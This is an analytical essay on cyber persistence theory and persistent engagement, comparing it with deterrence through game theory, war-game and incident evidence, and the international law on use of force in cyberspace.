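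He illustrates the trouble with red lines using EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows and became public in April 2017. Within seven months, hackers had used the flaw to hold data to ransom, destroy data while pretending to hold it to ransom, divert the traffic of bank customers, and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. To deter all this with red lines, a government would have had to foresee each use and announce a penalty in time. Fixing the flaw works against all these uses. But the example supports ordinary defence at least as well as it supports persistent engagement, since Microsoft had released a fix a month before the tool became public, and many of the victims had not installed it.

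The fait accompli category is also very broad. Perkovich (2022), in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, lists among the book's examples China's theft of aircraft designs, Russia's theft and political use of Democratic Party data, and the American and Israeli destruction of Iranian centrifuges. Stolen aircraft designs are plainly a gain, but wrecked centrifuges are a gain only in that delaying a rival is an advantage. The attackers might have wrecked them to prevent a bomb or to push Iran into negotiating, and calling the operation a fait accompli describes their method without identifying their purpose.

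### The contrast with nuclear and conventional war

Harknett thinks Americans have forgotten how strange an idea deterrence once was. He told the trade publication Fifth Domain (2017) that on the eve of D-Day, Congress would have politely dismissed anyone who proposed spending trillions on weapons the country meant never to use. Until 1945, a state's security depended on how well its own forces could attack and defend. Once one plane with one bomb could destroy a city, defence was hopeless, and strategists such as Bernard Brodie concluded that security would have to depend on the enemy deciding not to attack.

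In conventional war, the advantage shifts between attack and defence as weapons and tactics change, and a state is secure if it judges the balance correctly, which the European powers failed to do before the First World War. Years before he wrote about cyberspace, Harknett argued that conventional threats deter less reliably than nuclear ones because they are "contestable". An enemy can hope to stop an invading army but not every nuclear missile. Threats in cyberspace are even more contestable, since the target may only need to install an update to block an attack.

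On this view, a defender in cyberspace can win any given encounter without wearing the attacker down. An intruder who fails can try another route the next day with little extra effort. Some activity is always going on, so a strategy judged by the absence of activity will always seem to be failing. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the nuclear and cyber environments "mirror opposites" because restraint brings safety in the nuclear environment but losses in cyberspace.

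Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, also thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading, but he drew a different conclusion. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) points out that nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention, whereas most hostile activity in cyberspace is more like crime. Police, locks and prisons deter some burglaries, though not all. Nye seems right about this. Harknett's contrast is a good reason not to expect cyber deterrence to work as completely as nuclear deterrence has, but it leaves open whether deterrence can reduce the number or severity of attacks.

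### Contact, defence and attribution

The fact that anyone can attack a connected state at any moment doesn't mean everyone will. France and Germany share a long border without struggling for the initiative along it. Harknett acknowledged to Fifth Domain that not every actor is seeking an advantage all the time, but said planners must assume that somebody, somewhere, is. That is good advice for people defending a network, but it is less useful for judging deterrence, because a government usually wants to deter a particular rival from doing a particular thing.

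Connection also gives states something to lose, which Nye called entanglement. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank objected that the sale would hurt China too, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would similarly hurt China by damaging an economy it trades with. But Nye acknowledged that a small, precise attack might do the attacker little harm, and that North Korea has few economic ties to lose. Entanglement therefore protects most against serious attacks by well-connected states, and less against the daily theft that worries persistence theorists.

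Nye also thought that norms could restrain states, because breaking a taboo would damage their reputations. Harknett doubts that anyone can impose norms on cyberspace, and thinks they emerge from what states do. He says that if this is right, leaving aggression unanswered helps make it normal. Fischerkeller and Harknett add that some governments don't mind being exposed, and quote President Obama's view that the idea of shaming Russia rests on a misunderstanding of how Russia thinks.

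Defence is a more serious challenge to the theory. Nye argued that because attackers have limited time and money, better security can make some attacks not worth the trouble. He thought basic precautions could eliminate most attacks by unsophisticated hackers and let governments concentrate on the most skilled hackers, although he expected a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences. The theory also depends on a steady supply of vulnerabilities, which may change. *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi from September 2026, finds that AI models can now discover and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them, but can also harden software on a large scale. The case for constant offensive operations will be weaker if defenders eventually fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, but if they don't, the theorists'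 description of cyberspace will be more accurate than it was when they wrote it.

Erica Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan defend a more active version of deterrence by denial. They agree that threats of punishment borrowed from nuclear strategy are poorly suited to cyberspace. They suggest that a government should improve its own security and also target the servers, tools and organisations that attackers rely on, until the attackers expect to fail. Their model is conventional war, in which a state may decide not to invade because it expects a long, hard fight.

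In practice, this looks a lot like defend forward. Van de Velde (2023), in *Cyber Deterrence Is Dead! Long Live “Integrated Deterrence”!*, even calls persistent engagement the way the Pentagon carries out cyber deterrence. The disagreement is over whether hackers who keep losing their servers will give up, which would be deterrence, or carry on, as Harknett expects. The answer could well differ between a ransomware gang that needs a profit and an intelligence service with a budget and orders.

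Fischerkeller also objected in 2017 that deterrence requires a state to know whom to punish, while skilled operators can hide who they are. Nye replied that attribution is a matter of degree, and that different audiences need different amounts of it. A government can combine evidence from networks with other intelligence, and the attacker can never be sure how well it has hidden. The public is harder to convince without revealing sources, as Washington found when it blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony. Attributions can also be wrong, as when many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase before the Justice Department traced it to a gang led by two Israelis and an American. But denial and entanglement don't depend on knowing the culprit, and neither does publishing an attacker's code, which Nye counts as a punishment. Nye's argument is stronger on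 this point, and the persistence theorists have since relied more on other objections.

### Strategic competition or an intelligence contest

Other critics question the third step, that small gains add up. Joshua Rovner, scholar in residence at the NSA and Cyber Command in 2018 and 2019, argued in the debate published by Chesney and colleagues that most cyber conflict is an intelligence contest. Rival services steal information, protect their own, and corrupt or sabotage the other side's. They did this before computers, and Rovner sees no need for a new theory to explain the same activity now.

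Rovner does not defend deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side could deter the other from spying, although each came to observe some unwritten limits. He differs from the persistence theorists mainly over how much the contest can achieve. An intelligence service tries to know more than its rival without creating new dangers, and it does not expect a final victory. Jon Lindsay, another contributor, argues that the need for deception keeps the gains small, because more valuable targets are harder to fool and an attacker needs a separate deception for each well-defended network.

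Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that their critics are wrong to judge the strategic importance of cyber operations by whether they coerce. They agree that cyber operations coerce poorly, but argue that a state can shift the balance of power without coercing anyone. It also doesn't need to fool the best-defended targets if it can steal from hundreds or thousands of ordinary companies, as Chinese hackers did. Michael Warner, a historian at Cyber Command, supports their point about scale, noting that by the end of the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency could reach millions of Americans through social media, which no Cold War covert operation could have done in the same way.

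North Korea's thefts are the best evidence for their side, because stolen money clearly adds up and the regime could spend it on missiles. Stolen knowledge is more doubtful evidence. Fischerkeller cites estimates that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the US economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year, but the victim's loss does not equal the thief's gain. A company that steals the plans of a jet engine still has to learn how to build one. Rovner notes that China has had mixed results in using stolen information to reduce its military disadvantages. Maschmeyer (2021) also argues in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* that cyber operations depend on subversion, which limits what they can achieve.

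Lindsay attributes the theory's popularity to its usefulness to Cyber Command. He compares persistent engagement to strategic bombing, which American airmen promised could win wars on its own. That doctrine helped them build an independent air force, even though bombing often disappointed in practice. Similarly, a theory that cyber operations can change the balance of power without a war helps Cyber Command argue for more authority and money. This is a reason to look for support from people who don't work with the command, though it doesn't make the theory false.

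### Deterrence above and below the threshold of armed conflict

Officials have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, and it has not happened. Nye asked whether this meant that deterrence had worked. Van de Velde thinks deterrence is part of the explanation. In his view, states have refrained from shutting down American infrastructure because doing so in peacetime would serve no purpose and because the United States would retaliate severely. *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report (Siebens and Pytlak 2025), likewise suggests that very severe attacks may be rare because attackers fear the consequences.

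The persistence theorists largely agree, and this is their main reply to their critics. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that threats of retaliation, including retaliation outside cyberspace, appear to dissuade states from cyber operations equivalent to an armed attack. They want to keep deterrence for crises and wars, but they object that the United States has also relied on it against activity below that threshold, where they think it cannot work. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the one the title of their 2017 article suggests.

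One of the two reasons they give for the failure is that American threats have been vague. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2011 that there was value in keeping the definition of cyberwar "somewhat ambiguous, as a deterrent". Schelling had warned decades earlier that vague commitments invite a rival to test them with small violations. But Kenneth Rapuano, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 2017 that specific criteria would encourage adversaries to inch up to the line, while general ones would be too ambiguous to mean much.

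The other reason is that the United States has never punished low-level hacking severely enough to outweigh what the hackers gain. It has imposed sanctions, indicted hackers, expelled diplomats and occasionally retaliated in cyberspace. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite a study of nearly 200 cases of American economic sanctions, which achieved their aims about 30 percent of the time, and a UN study in which targeted sanctions changed a state's behaviour in only 10 percent of cases. Threats of heavier punishment are hard to believe. Van de Velde points out that Washington can't respond to China's theft of personnel records by turning off China's electricity. Some officials also feared an exchange of cyberattacks, in which the United States would have more to lose because of its dependence on networks.

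These are strong points against the policy the United States followed, but they are weaker as proof that no policy could work. American sanctions succeeded at close to the 35 percent rate that Downes found for compellence in general, so the poor record may have little to do with cyberspace. Pressure also appears to have worked at least once. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, point out that China drastically reduced its theft of intellectual property after the Obama administration put it under sustained political pressure from 2013. China did so although nobody had threatened it with war and its networks were as connected as before.

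A single threshold may also be too crude. In *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2022) distinguish general deterrence, which roughly means discouraging a rival's hostility as a whole, from specific deterrence, which roughly means discouraging one particular act. A government that can't stop espionage might still persuade a rival not to shut down hospitals, even if a brief shutdown would fall short of an armed attack. They conclude that deterrence is possible under some conditions, and that near-constant offensive operations are not enough to deal with every kind of attacker.

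The absence of cyberattacks above the threshold of armed conflict is also hard to interpret. According to a Lowy Institute review, *Cyber Persistence Theory* says this is not just luck, because the structure of cyberspace encourages states to compete below that threshold. In 2021, two of its authors had credited deterrence. Both explanations could be true, since a state may refrain from a devastating attack both because it fears the response and because it can get what it wants more easily without one. If so, the absence of such attacks can't show how much each cause contributes.

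### New calls for a credible deterrent

By 2025 persistent engagement was established enough to attract critics. Siebens and Pytlak describe it as the prevailing wisdom in much of the defence community, and argue that states gave up on punishment too early. They think better defence and resilience, though essential, deter attackers less than governments assume. They want states to say which acts they will punish, write the rules into treaties and domestic law, agree on standards of evidence for naming culprits, and impose sanctions, indictments or lawful countermeasures when someone breaks the rules. They think the main obstacle is weak political resolve rather than technology.

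They share Fischerkeller and Harknett's diagnosis that vague threats invite probing, but draw the opposite conclusion. Whether they are right depends on whether governments can make clear threats without implying that anything just below the threshold will go unpunished. Their comparison with law enforcement suggests a way to do this, because a law can attach small penalties to small offences and large ones to large offences. But they also point out that states hold back partly because they spy on one another and don't want to suffer the penalties they would have to impose.

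The calls in 2026 have mostly concerned China's hidden access to American infrastructure. Ferren and colleagues conclude that the United States lacks a credible deterrent, and that its offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity. They want more of those operations, as well as sanctions, export controls, coordinated action by allies, better information about Chinese intrusions and stronger defences at home. When Trump went to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* urged him to make clear that the United States would no longer let adversaries hold civilian infrastructure hostage, and to be ready to impose penalties quickly if Chinese hackers kept their access.

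China's behaviour here does not fit cyber persistence theory well. Access to a water plant brings China little while it lies unused, and Siebens and Pytlak suggest that China may have meant such access to discourage American leaders from supporting Taiwan. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states to prefer targets that bring immediate gains over those that might give them leverage later. Ward's account of the book suggests that they also think it unwise to plan on holding particular targets at risk, because networks change too quickly, though China has apparently decided that it is worth the effort. The theorists could answer that hidden access is itself an advantage that China has taken without a threat, but such access is useful mainly because China might later use it to back a demand.

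### Explanation or description

Healey and Snyder suspect that much of the enthusiasm for the theory comes from how well it describes the last few years of cyber conflict. States do steal, probe and sabotage continuously, and they seldom make explicit demands. It is harder to tell whether the structure of cyberspace causes this behavior.

Nearly every country is on the internet, but only some run large campaigns of theft or sabotage, so connection alone cannot explain these campaigns. China stole less for a time under political pressure, while the structure of the network stayed the same. A government's aims and its relations with its rivals must explain much of the difference. Proponents of persistent engagement can reply that a structural theory describes pressures, and that states lose ground if they ignore them. They believe this happened to the United States while it relied on deterrence.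 Confirming this would require comparing the United States with a similarly exposed country that acted persistently and lost less, and there is no obvious candidate.

It is also unclear what evidence would count against the theory of persistent engagement. Healey asked in 2018 for criteria by which outsiders could tell that it was failing, and he and Snyder were still asking in 2026. Supporters can cite a decline in attacks as evidence that it is working, and explain continued attacks by saying that the United States has not yet been persistent enough. Defenders of deterrence can similarly always blame a failure on a threat that was too weak or too vague.

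Perkovich, who admires the book's analysis of how networks shape competition, notes that people built cyberspace, unlike the natural world, and keep changing it. They could ease the pressure to act first by making software harder to break into or agreeing to leave some targets alone. Persistent engagement can instead increase that pressure by persuading rivals that restraint will not keep them safe.

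## How continuous operations are supposed to stay limited

Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states that hack one another all year round to keep their operations short of war, even if none of them believes restraint will make it safer. They think that rivals who want to avoid war learn each other's limits by running into them, so more contact should make the limits clearer. Cyber Command made the same prediction in its 2018 Command Vision, which presented persistent engagement as a way to clarify which behaviour is acceptable and to make cyberspace more stable.

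### Bargaining through actions

Continuous operations are supposed to stay limited through tacit bargaining, an idea that comes from Schelling. He observed in 1960 that enemies who completely distrust each other still share some interests, such as avoiding false alarms and not letting a third party drag them into a war. They can act on these interests without signing anything. Each side behaves in a recognisable pattern, from which the other can infer its limits, and looks for a similar pattern in return.

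Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, turned to tacit bargaining because formal talks had achieved little. A UN expert group on cyber norms deadlocked in 2017. Xi Jinping had promised Barack Obama in 2015 that China would not steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but they cite evidence that Chinese hackers carried on. Healey and Snyder, by contrast, count the fall in Chinese theft as a success for political pressure.

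An invented case shows how tacit bargaining might work. Operators from state A get into the system through which B's banks settle payments and read messages for a year without changing anything. B finds them, throws them out and starts reading A's settlement messages, also without changing anything. The governments haven't discussed any of this, but each now has some reason to think that the other will tolerate reading but not tampering. In the terms of the longer paper titled *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller 2018), the settlement system is a focal point, where both sides' attention converges, and the range of behaviour they come to accept there is a boundary condition.

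Real examples are harder to find. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’*, suggest that North Korea and the United States have reached an understanding that North Korea will steal money and the United States will try to stop it, but neither will attack the integrity of a currency, which could bring down the global financial system. This may be a tacit agreement, but North Korea wants to spend the money it steals, so it has a strong reason to preserve the currency's value whatever the United States does.

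### Agreed competition and its ceiling

Fischerkeller and Harknett think this bargaining has already produced an "agreed competition", an unspoken understanding that rivals may compete in cyberspace short of armed conflict. They adapted the term from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist of the 1960s, who wrote of an "agreed battle" in which both sides accept limits. In Kahn's account, the two sides need not understand the limits in the same way or intend to keep to them forever. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019), Fischerkeller and Harknett say the competition ranges from doing nothing to operations just short of those with effects equivalent to an armed attack. They believe states have tacitly accepted this upper limit but are still working out what is acceptable below it.

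*Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018) explains why states would accept a limit short of armed attack. A destructive war in cyberspace would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. An armed attack would also give the victim a legal claim to self-defence, which could include missile strikes. A state that is already gaining from operations below that limit has little reason to take these risks.

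Proponents of persistent engagement reserve the word "escalation" for crossing the threshold of armed conflict. When a state breaks into more systems, or works through more countries' networks, they call it "interaction". The distinction is reasonable, but it makes it easier to meet the theory's main prediction, that continuous operations will not escalate, because a campaign can grow tenfold without counting as escalation.

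Cyber operations have occasionally exceeded the upper limit. Fischerkeller and Harknett count Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and an intrusion that damaged a German steel mill, which Germany's information security office reported in 2014. They point out that neither led to an escalating conflict. The steel mill is poor evidence for this, since nobody publicly established who was responsible and Germany had nobody to retaliate against. Iran had a good idea whom to blame for Stuxnet, and many Americans saw its later attacks on New York financial firms as retaliation. Those attacks were a nuisance and cost money, but fell far short of war.

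Fischerkeller thinks the competition can last only if rivals understand its boundaries and none falls so far behind that fighting looks better than continuing to lose. Smeets asked what would happen if persistent engagement worked so well that it put an adversary in that position. Fischerkeller and Harknett accepted that the losing state might turn to war or the threat of it, and concluded that the stronger side should then show restraint. This is a large concession, because a state that is supposed to seize the initiative and keep it must also ease off once it has been too successful. It would have to judge when to do so using incomplete evidence about its rival's losses.

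### A thermostat or a spiral

Healey and Snyder doubt that the competition will limit itself. In a stable system, a disturbance sets off a reaction that cancels it, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In an unstable system, each push leads to another in the same direction. They look for a similar correcting reaction in cyberspace and do not find one.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that an empire stops expanding once projecting power further from home costs more than it gains. But reaching a more distant network costs a hacker little extra. States can also settle into a balance when a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attack, because each can then protect itself without frightening the others. But Healey and Snyder think that the main cyber powers all regard offence as a vital tool, which leads each to answer the others' preparations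 with more of its own.

Healey and Snyder accept that three decades of hacking have not led to war, but think this may reflect the general restraint of the great powers, which have also avoided attacking each other by other means. *Victory reimagined* (Schroeder, Scott and Herr, 2022) had reported the same worry among earlier critics. Hacking may even have let rivals release tension, as many observers think colonial competition did for Europe in the three decades before the First World War. Healey and Snyder note that colonial competition worked this way only for a time.

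Tacit bargaining also requires rivals to recognise one another's moves, which is difficult if they are pursuing different goals. In Healey and Snyder's account, Vladimir Putin wants to destabilise the West so that his own government feels secure. Xi Jinping wants foreign technology and the ability to credibly threaten American infrastructure. The United States has the most powerful cyber forces and does not want to give up any advantage. According to US intelligence, Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he thought the United States was behind two embarrassments for Russia, the Panama Papers leak about offshore finance and the Olympic doping scandal. If so, he was retaliating for something the Americans did not think they had done, and they saw his retaliation as unprovoked.

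A single government may also send several messages at once. Suppose American commanders decide that a Chinese intrusion was ordinary spying and leave it unanswered to show that they accept such spying. The Justice Department may still indict the hackers, the Treasury may impose sanctions on them, and another military unit may break into Chinese infrastructure to prepare for a war. Officials in Beijing would have to guess which of these was the American position. Healey and Snyder think these officials might even count unflattering newspaper stories about Chinese leaders as hostile moves. The two sides have few other channels for correcting a mistake.

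Whether continuous operations stay limited depends largely on what the rivals want. In what Healey and Snyder call a balanced competition, each side tries to gain as much as it can within a limited contest, and neither wants nor expects overall dominance. Healey and Snyder compare this to trade between democracies. The rivals may not need to agree on any rules, since each may stay within limits simply because it would lose too much by going further.

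In a competition for dominance, each side holds back for now but hopes to tip the balance decisively and then impose its own rules. Losing would be much worse than in a balanced competition, so each side will take greater risks before it gives in. Rules would be more useful but also harder to agree on. Such contests have ended in different ways. In 1898, Britain made France back down at Fashoda, in Sudan, without a war. In 1999, India and Pakistan kept their fighting at Kargil limited, although both had nuclear weapons. The great powers got through several crises after 1905 before one led to the First World War.

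Healey and Snyder think that cyber persistence theory leans towards balanced competition but that American leaders increasingly want dominance. They quote the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber, who said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". They also cite Rudd's background in special operations, which they think has more of a bias for action than signals intelligence. However, a commander's previous career seems much weaker evidence than what the government says it wants. They think stability could come if the rivals started playing the same game or if political tensions eased greatly, for example because Russia's leaders stopped fearing regime change, but they see little sign of either.

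### What the theorists can answer

Fischerkeller and Harknett had dealt with part of this objection years earlier. Jim Miller and Neal Pollard, who supported persistent engagement, had argued in Lawfare against the idea of an agreed competition confined to cyberspace, partly because they worried that adversaries would cheat. In *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* (2019), Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that states cheat on treaties too. They added that "agreed" meant only that states had shown by their behaviour that they would compete hard without going to war, not that they approved of each other's actions.

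This is a good answer to the point about different games. Putin and Xi only have to conclude, each for his own reasons, that a war would not be worth fighting, even if they don't share Washington's view of the contest. Healey and Snyder allow for this when they say that prudence can be enough in a balanced competition.

The theorists can agree with their critics about dominance. They wrote in 2018 that nobody can sustain dominance in cyberspace, because cyberspace changes too quickly, and that the most a state can hope for is a superiority that others keep contesting. A government that seeks dominance is therefore misapplying the theory. This is probably their best reply, but it defends the theory by faulting current policy. The competition would stay limited only if the United States sought less than some of its officials say they want.

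Their claim that persistent engagement itself creates a balance is less convincing. They say it prevents any state from losing too much power relative to the others, and they blame instability on ineffective or absent engagement. But both sides cannot gain relative power at once. If American operations succeed, some rival is losing ground, which they say could drive it to war. Lin (2021) makes a related point in *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*, that the United States may be justified in contesting China under the Command Vision but has not reconciled this with accepting similar Chinese efforts against itself.

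### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Healey and Snyder consider tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the closest match to this kind of bargaining, though a poor one. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, which here can stand for holding back or attacking. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, but two players who meet repeatedly do better if both hold back.

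A player using tit-for-tat holds back in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The strategy won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Two such players who never make a mistake hold back forever and each earn 3 a round.

Now suppose that each player occasionally does the opposite of what it intended, and A attacks by mistake. In the next round, B copies the attack, while A copies B's earlier restraint. They then keep swapping roles, each getting 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5, until someone makes another mistake. If the player due to attack holds back, both return to restraint, but if the player due to hold back attacks, both attack in every round and earn 1 each until a further mistake sets them taking turns again.

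Any single mistake during peace or mutual attack leads to taking turns. A mistake while they are taking turns is equally likely to lead to peace or to mutual attack. Over a long game, the players therefore spend half their time taking turns, a quarter at peace and a quarter in mutual attack. All four outcomes are equally common, and each player's average is:

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give this result in general form. It holds however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes prolong both the quarrels and the peace. The mistake rate only determines how quickly the expected payoff falls. If each player makes a mistake once in 100 moves, the expected payoff is 2.90 in the tenth round, 2.58 in the fiftieth and 2.38 in the hundredth. If each makes a mistake once in 1,000 moves, it is still 2.90 in the hundredth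 round.

Misreading the other side has the same effect. If B mistakes A's spying for sabotage and replies with sabotage, the game continues as if B had attacked by accident, except that B thinks it is retaliating and A thinks B started it. A government that always retaliates in kind has no way to end a conflict that began with such a misunderstanding. These misreadings are plausible in cyberspace because spies and saboteurs need much the same access. Even a defender that can tell intrusions apart may not respond to them differently. According to War on the Rocks, American policymakers have tended to treat Volt Typhoon, which prepares for disruption, much like Salt Typhoon, which is a different kind of threat.

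More forgiving strategies do better. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that a player can repair much of the damage without inviting exploitation by sometimes cooperating regardless of what the other did. Under another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and changes if it earned 1 or 0. Two such players recover from a mistake after one round of mutual attack and average about 2.95 when each errs once in 100 moves. But against someone who always attacks, such a player holds back every other round, so the attacker averages almost 3, about as much as it would earn from peace.

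People seem to learn some of this without being told. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them with a known chance that the computer would reverse a move. In games with such errors, where the payoffs could support cooperation, players kept cooperating 63 to 77 percent of the time right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. Few used plain tit-for-tat, and many waited for two defections before punishing.

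The example therefore leaves out the patience that real players often show and the ability of governments to telephone each other. It also leaves out some dangers. The payoffs never change, so the hundredth attack does no more harm than the first and nobody can start a war. Mistakes occur independently and at a steady rate, whereas governments may be more likely to misread each other during a crisis, when both are frightened. Each player immediately sees what the other did, but a state may discover an intrusion a year late. And if two governments would both rather keep hacking each other than both stop, their contest isn't a prisoner's dilemma. "Holding back" would then have to mean staying within limits, which they may not agree on.

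### Evidence from games, surveys and incidents

For years, most officials and academics assumed that cyberattacks were dangerously likely to escalate. According to an Atlantic Council expert discussion, later studies of how people respond to such attacks in practice have found little support for this. There are even signs that cyber operations can help calm a crisis, because they are less violent than bombing and easier to deny.

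The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider examined six war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, in which officials and other experts played American decision-makers in a crisis. In five of the six, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to attack networks. They were also generally reluctant to retaliate when the enemy attacked American networks.

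The players in the games held back largely because they feared escalation. Under persistent engagement, officials are supposed to treat operations on foreign networks as routine. If they stop fearing escalation, the games may no longer be a good guide to what they will do.

In *Cyber Operations in Conflict* (2018), Benjamin Jensen and David Banks used repeated war games in which players could combine cyber operations with diplomatic, economic and military moves. Players mostly used cyber operations to support other moves, and seldom as a step towards a larger fight. War games let organisers stage an attack on something vital even if no such attack has ever happened. But the players know that nobody will die, and a game with American players reveals little about how leaders in Beijing would react. Each of Schneider's six games involved many people but produced only one course of events, so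 the sample is small.

Surveys can reach many more people and isolate a single cause. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider described attacks on the United States to Americans and randomly varied how the enemy carried them out. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even if they thought the damage was comparable. The random assignment makes this good evidence about public opinion. But leaders who have just lost something they consider essential to national survival may react differently, and they may know much more about what comes next.

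Records of real incidents avoid that problem. Brandon Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled a dataset of publicly known cyber operations between rival states, which they used in their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018). In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Jensen reported on a version with 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. The victim retaliated in cyberspace within a year in 89 cases, or about a third, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website.

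The dataset omits operations that stayed secret, and counting only replies in cyberspace misses other kinds of response. Attackers may also have avoided the targets most likely to provoke a war, in which case the record reflects their careful choice of targets. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, adds that cyber weapons have almost always served tactical purposes, partly because attackers could not predict their effects with confidence. The record therefore contains very few attacks on vital targets.

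The record of past cyber operations is good evidence that ordinary theft and disruption rarely lead to war, but it leaves a wide range of possibilities for attacks on vital targets. As a rough calculation, suppose that 272 similar, independent operations had taken place and none had led to war. At the 95 percent confidence level, the chance of war from each could still be as high as about 1 percent. If only ten of them had hit something the victim considered vital, the chance of war from an attack of that kind could be as high as 26 percent. Stuxnet is the best-known attack on a vital target, but it is a single case, against a state much weaker than its attackers.

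The past may also become a poorer guide to the risk of escalation. Just Security notes that serious escalation has been rare partly because people calibrated and controlled the operations, which they may not do when AI agents act autonomously. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that AI is bringing the effects of cyber operations closer to those of physical weapons. If so, victims may become less inclined to treat a cyberattack as milder than a bombing.

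### Where international law puts the ceiling

Fischerkeller and Harknett use armed attack, a term from international law, to define the ceiling, but lawyers disagree about what it covers. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 recognises their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. The Charter was signed in 1945, and governments have had to work out for themselves how it applies to computers.

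Most legal analyses start from "scale and effects", a phrase that the International Court of Justice used in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, to distinguish armed attacks from lesser incidents. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial legal study of cyber operations, uses the same test to decide whether an operation counts as force at all. A cyber operation counts if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as force. The manual suggests considering factors such as how severe the harm is, how directly it follows and whether the operation has a military character.

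The test gives a fairly clear answer if A, in the earlier example, disables the cooling system and B's chips burn. That looks like a use of force, much as if A had sent someone with explosives. If A instead corrupts B's training data, nothing is physically damaged, but B may lose months of work and a lot of money. Many lawyers would hesitate to call this force, though France said in 2019 that an operation could count as force even without physical damage, depending on the circumstances.

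Governments also disagree about when a victim may reply with force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Many other states think that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack, and that the victim of a lesser one may not reply with force. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but could not agree on whether it was an armed attack. Two rivals could likewise accept the same test and still disagree about whether one of them had exceeded the limit.

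Most of what Cyber Command does is well below this level, where even close allies disagree about what the law forbids. They agree that a state must not intervene coercively in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as how to run its elections. Britain's position, set out by then attorney general Jeremy Wright in May 2018, is that current international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. The French armed forces ministry, however, said in September 2019 that a foreign state can breach French sovereignty merely by getting into French systems without permission. The Pentagon's general counsel, Ney, came closer to the British view in his 2020 speech but did not fully adopt it.

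Suppose Cyber Command wipes a rented server in Lyon without asking France. On the British view, this is probably lawful as long as it does not coerce France. On the French view, it is unlawful, and France may respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to make the offender stop. The British view gives France no right to countermeasures, but it would also let France break into an American server in return.

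The persistence theorists say that most of these operations are not coercive. If so, the ban on intervention does not cover them, and on the British view little else in international law restricts them. American operators could therefore believe that they were keeping within the limits of agreed competition while a government that shared France's view recorded a new violation every week. France decides case by case whether to respond to a breach, so it can choose to let one pass.

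## Whether continuous disruption has reduced attacks

Even cyber operations that stay well below an armed attack use up access to target networks, occupy scarce experts and irritate allies, so they need a benefit to justify them. Cyber Command promised in its 2018 Command Vision that such operations would burden adversaries, "compelling them to shift resources to defense and reduce attacks".

### The friction argument

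Officials call these burdens friction. A hacking group has only so many skilled people. If some of them have to repair what an American operation has broken, they can't attack anyone in the meantime. The argument has four steps, and each should leave different evidence.

| Step | What one would expect to see | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operation disrupts the adversary | Servers go silent or tools stop working | Backup servers take over |
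| The adversary has to repair and defend | New servers and code, internal investigations, staff moved to security | Repairs are quick and cheap |
| Repair and defence take resources away from attacks | Longer gaps between campaigns, fewer targets | The government paying for the attacks raises the budget |
| Attacks decline | Fewer or milder attacks over several years | Other attackers fill the gap, or the same ones take more risks |

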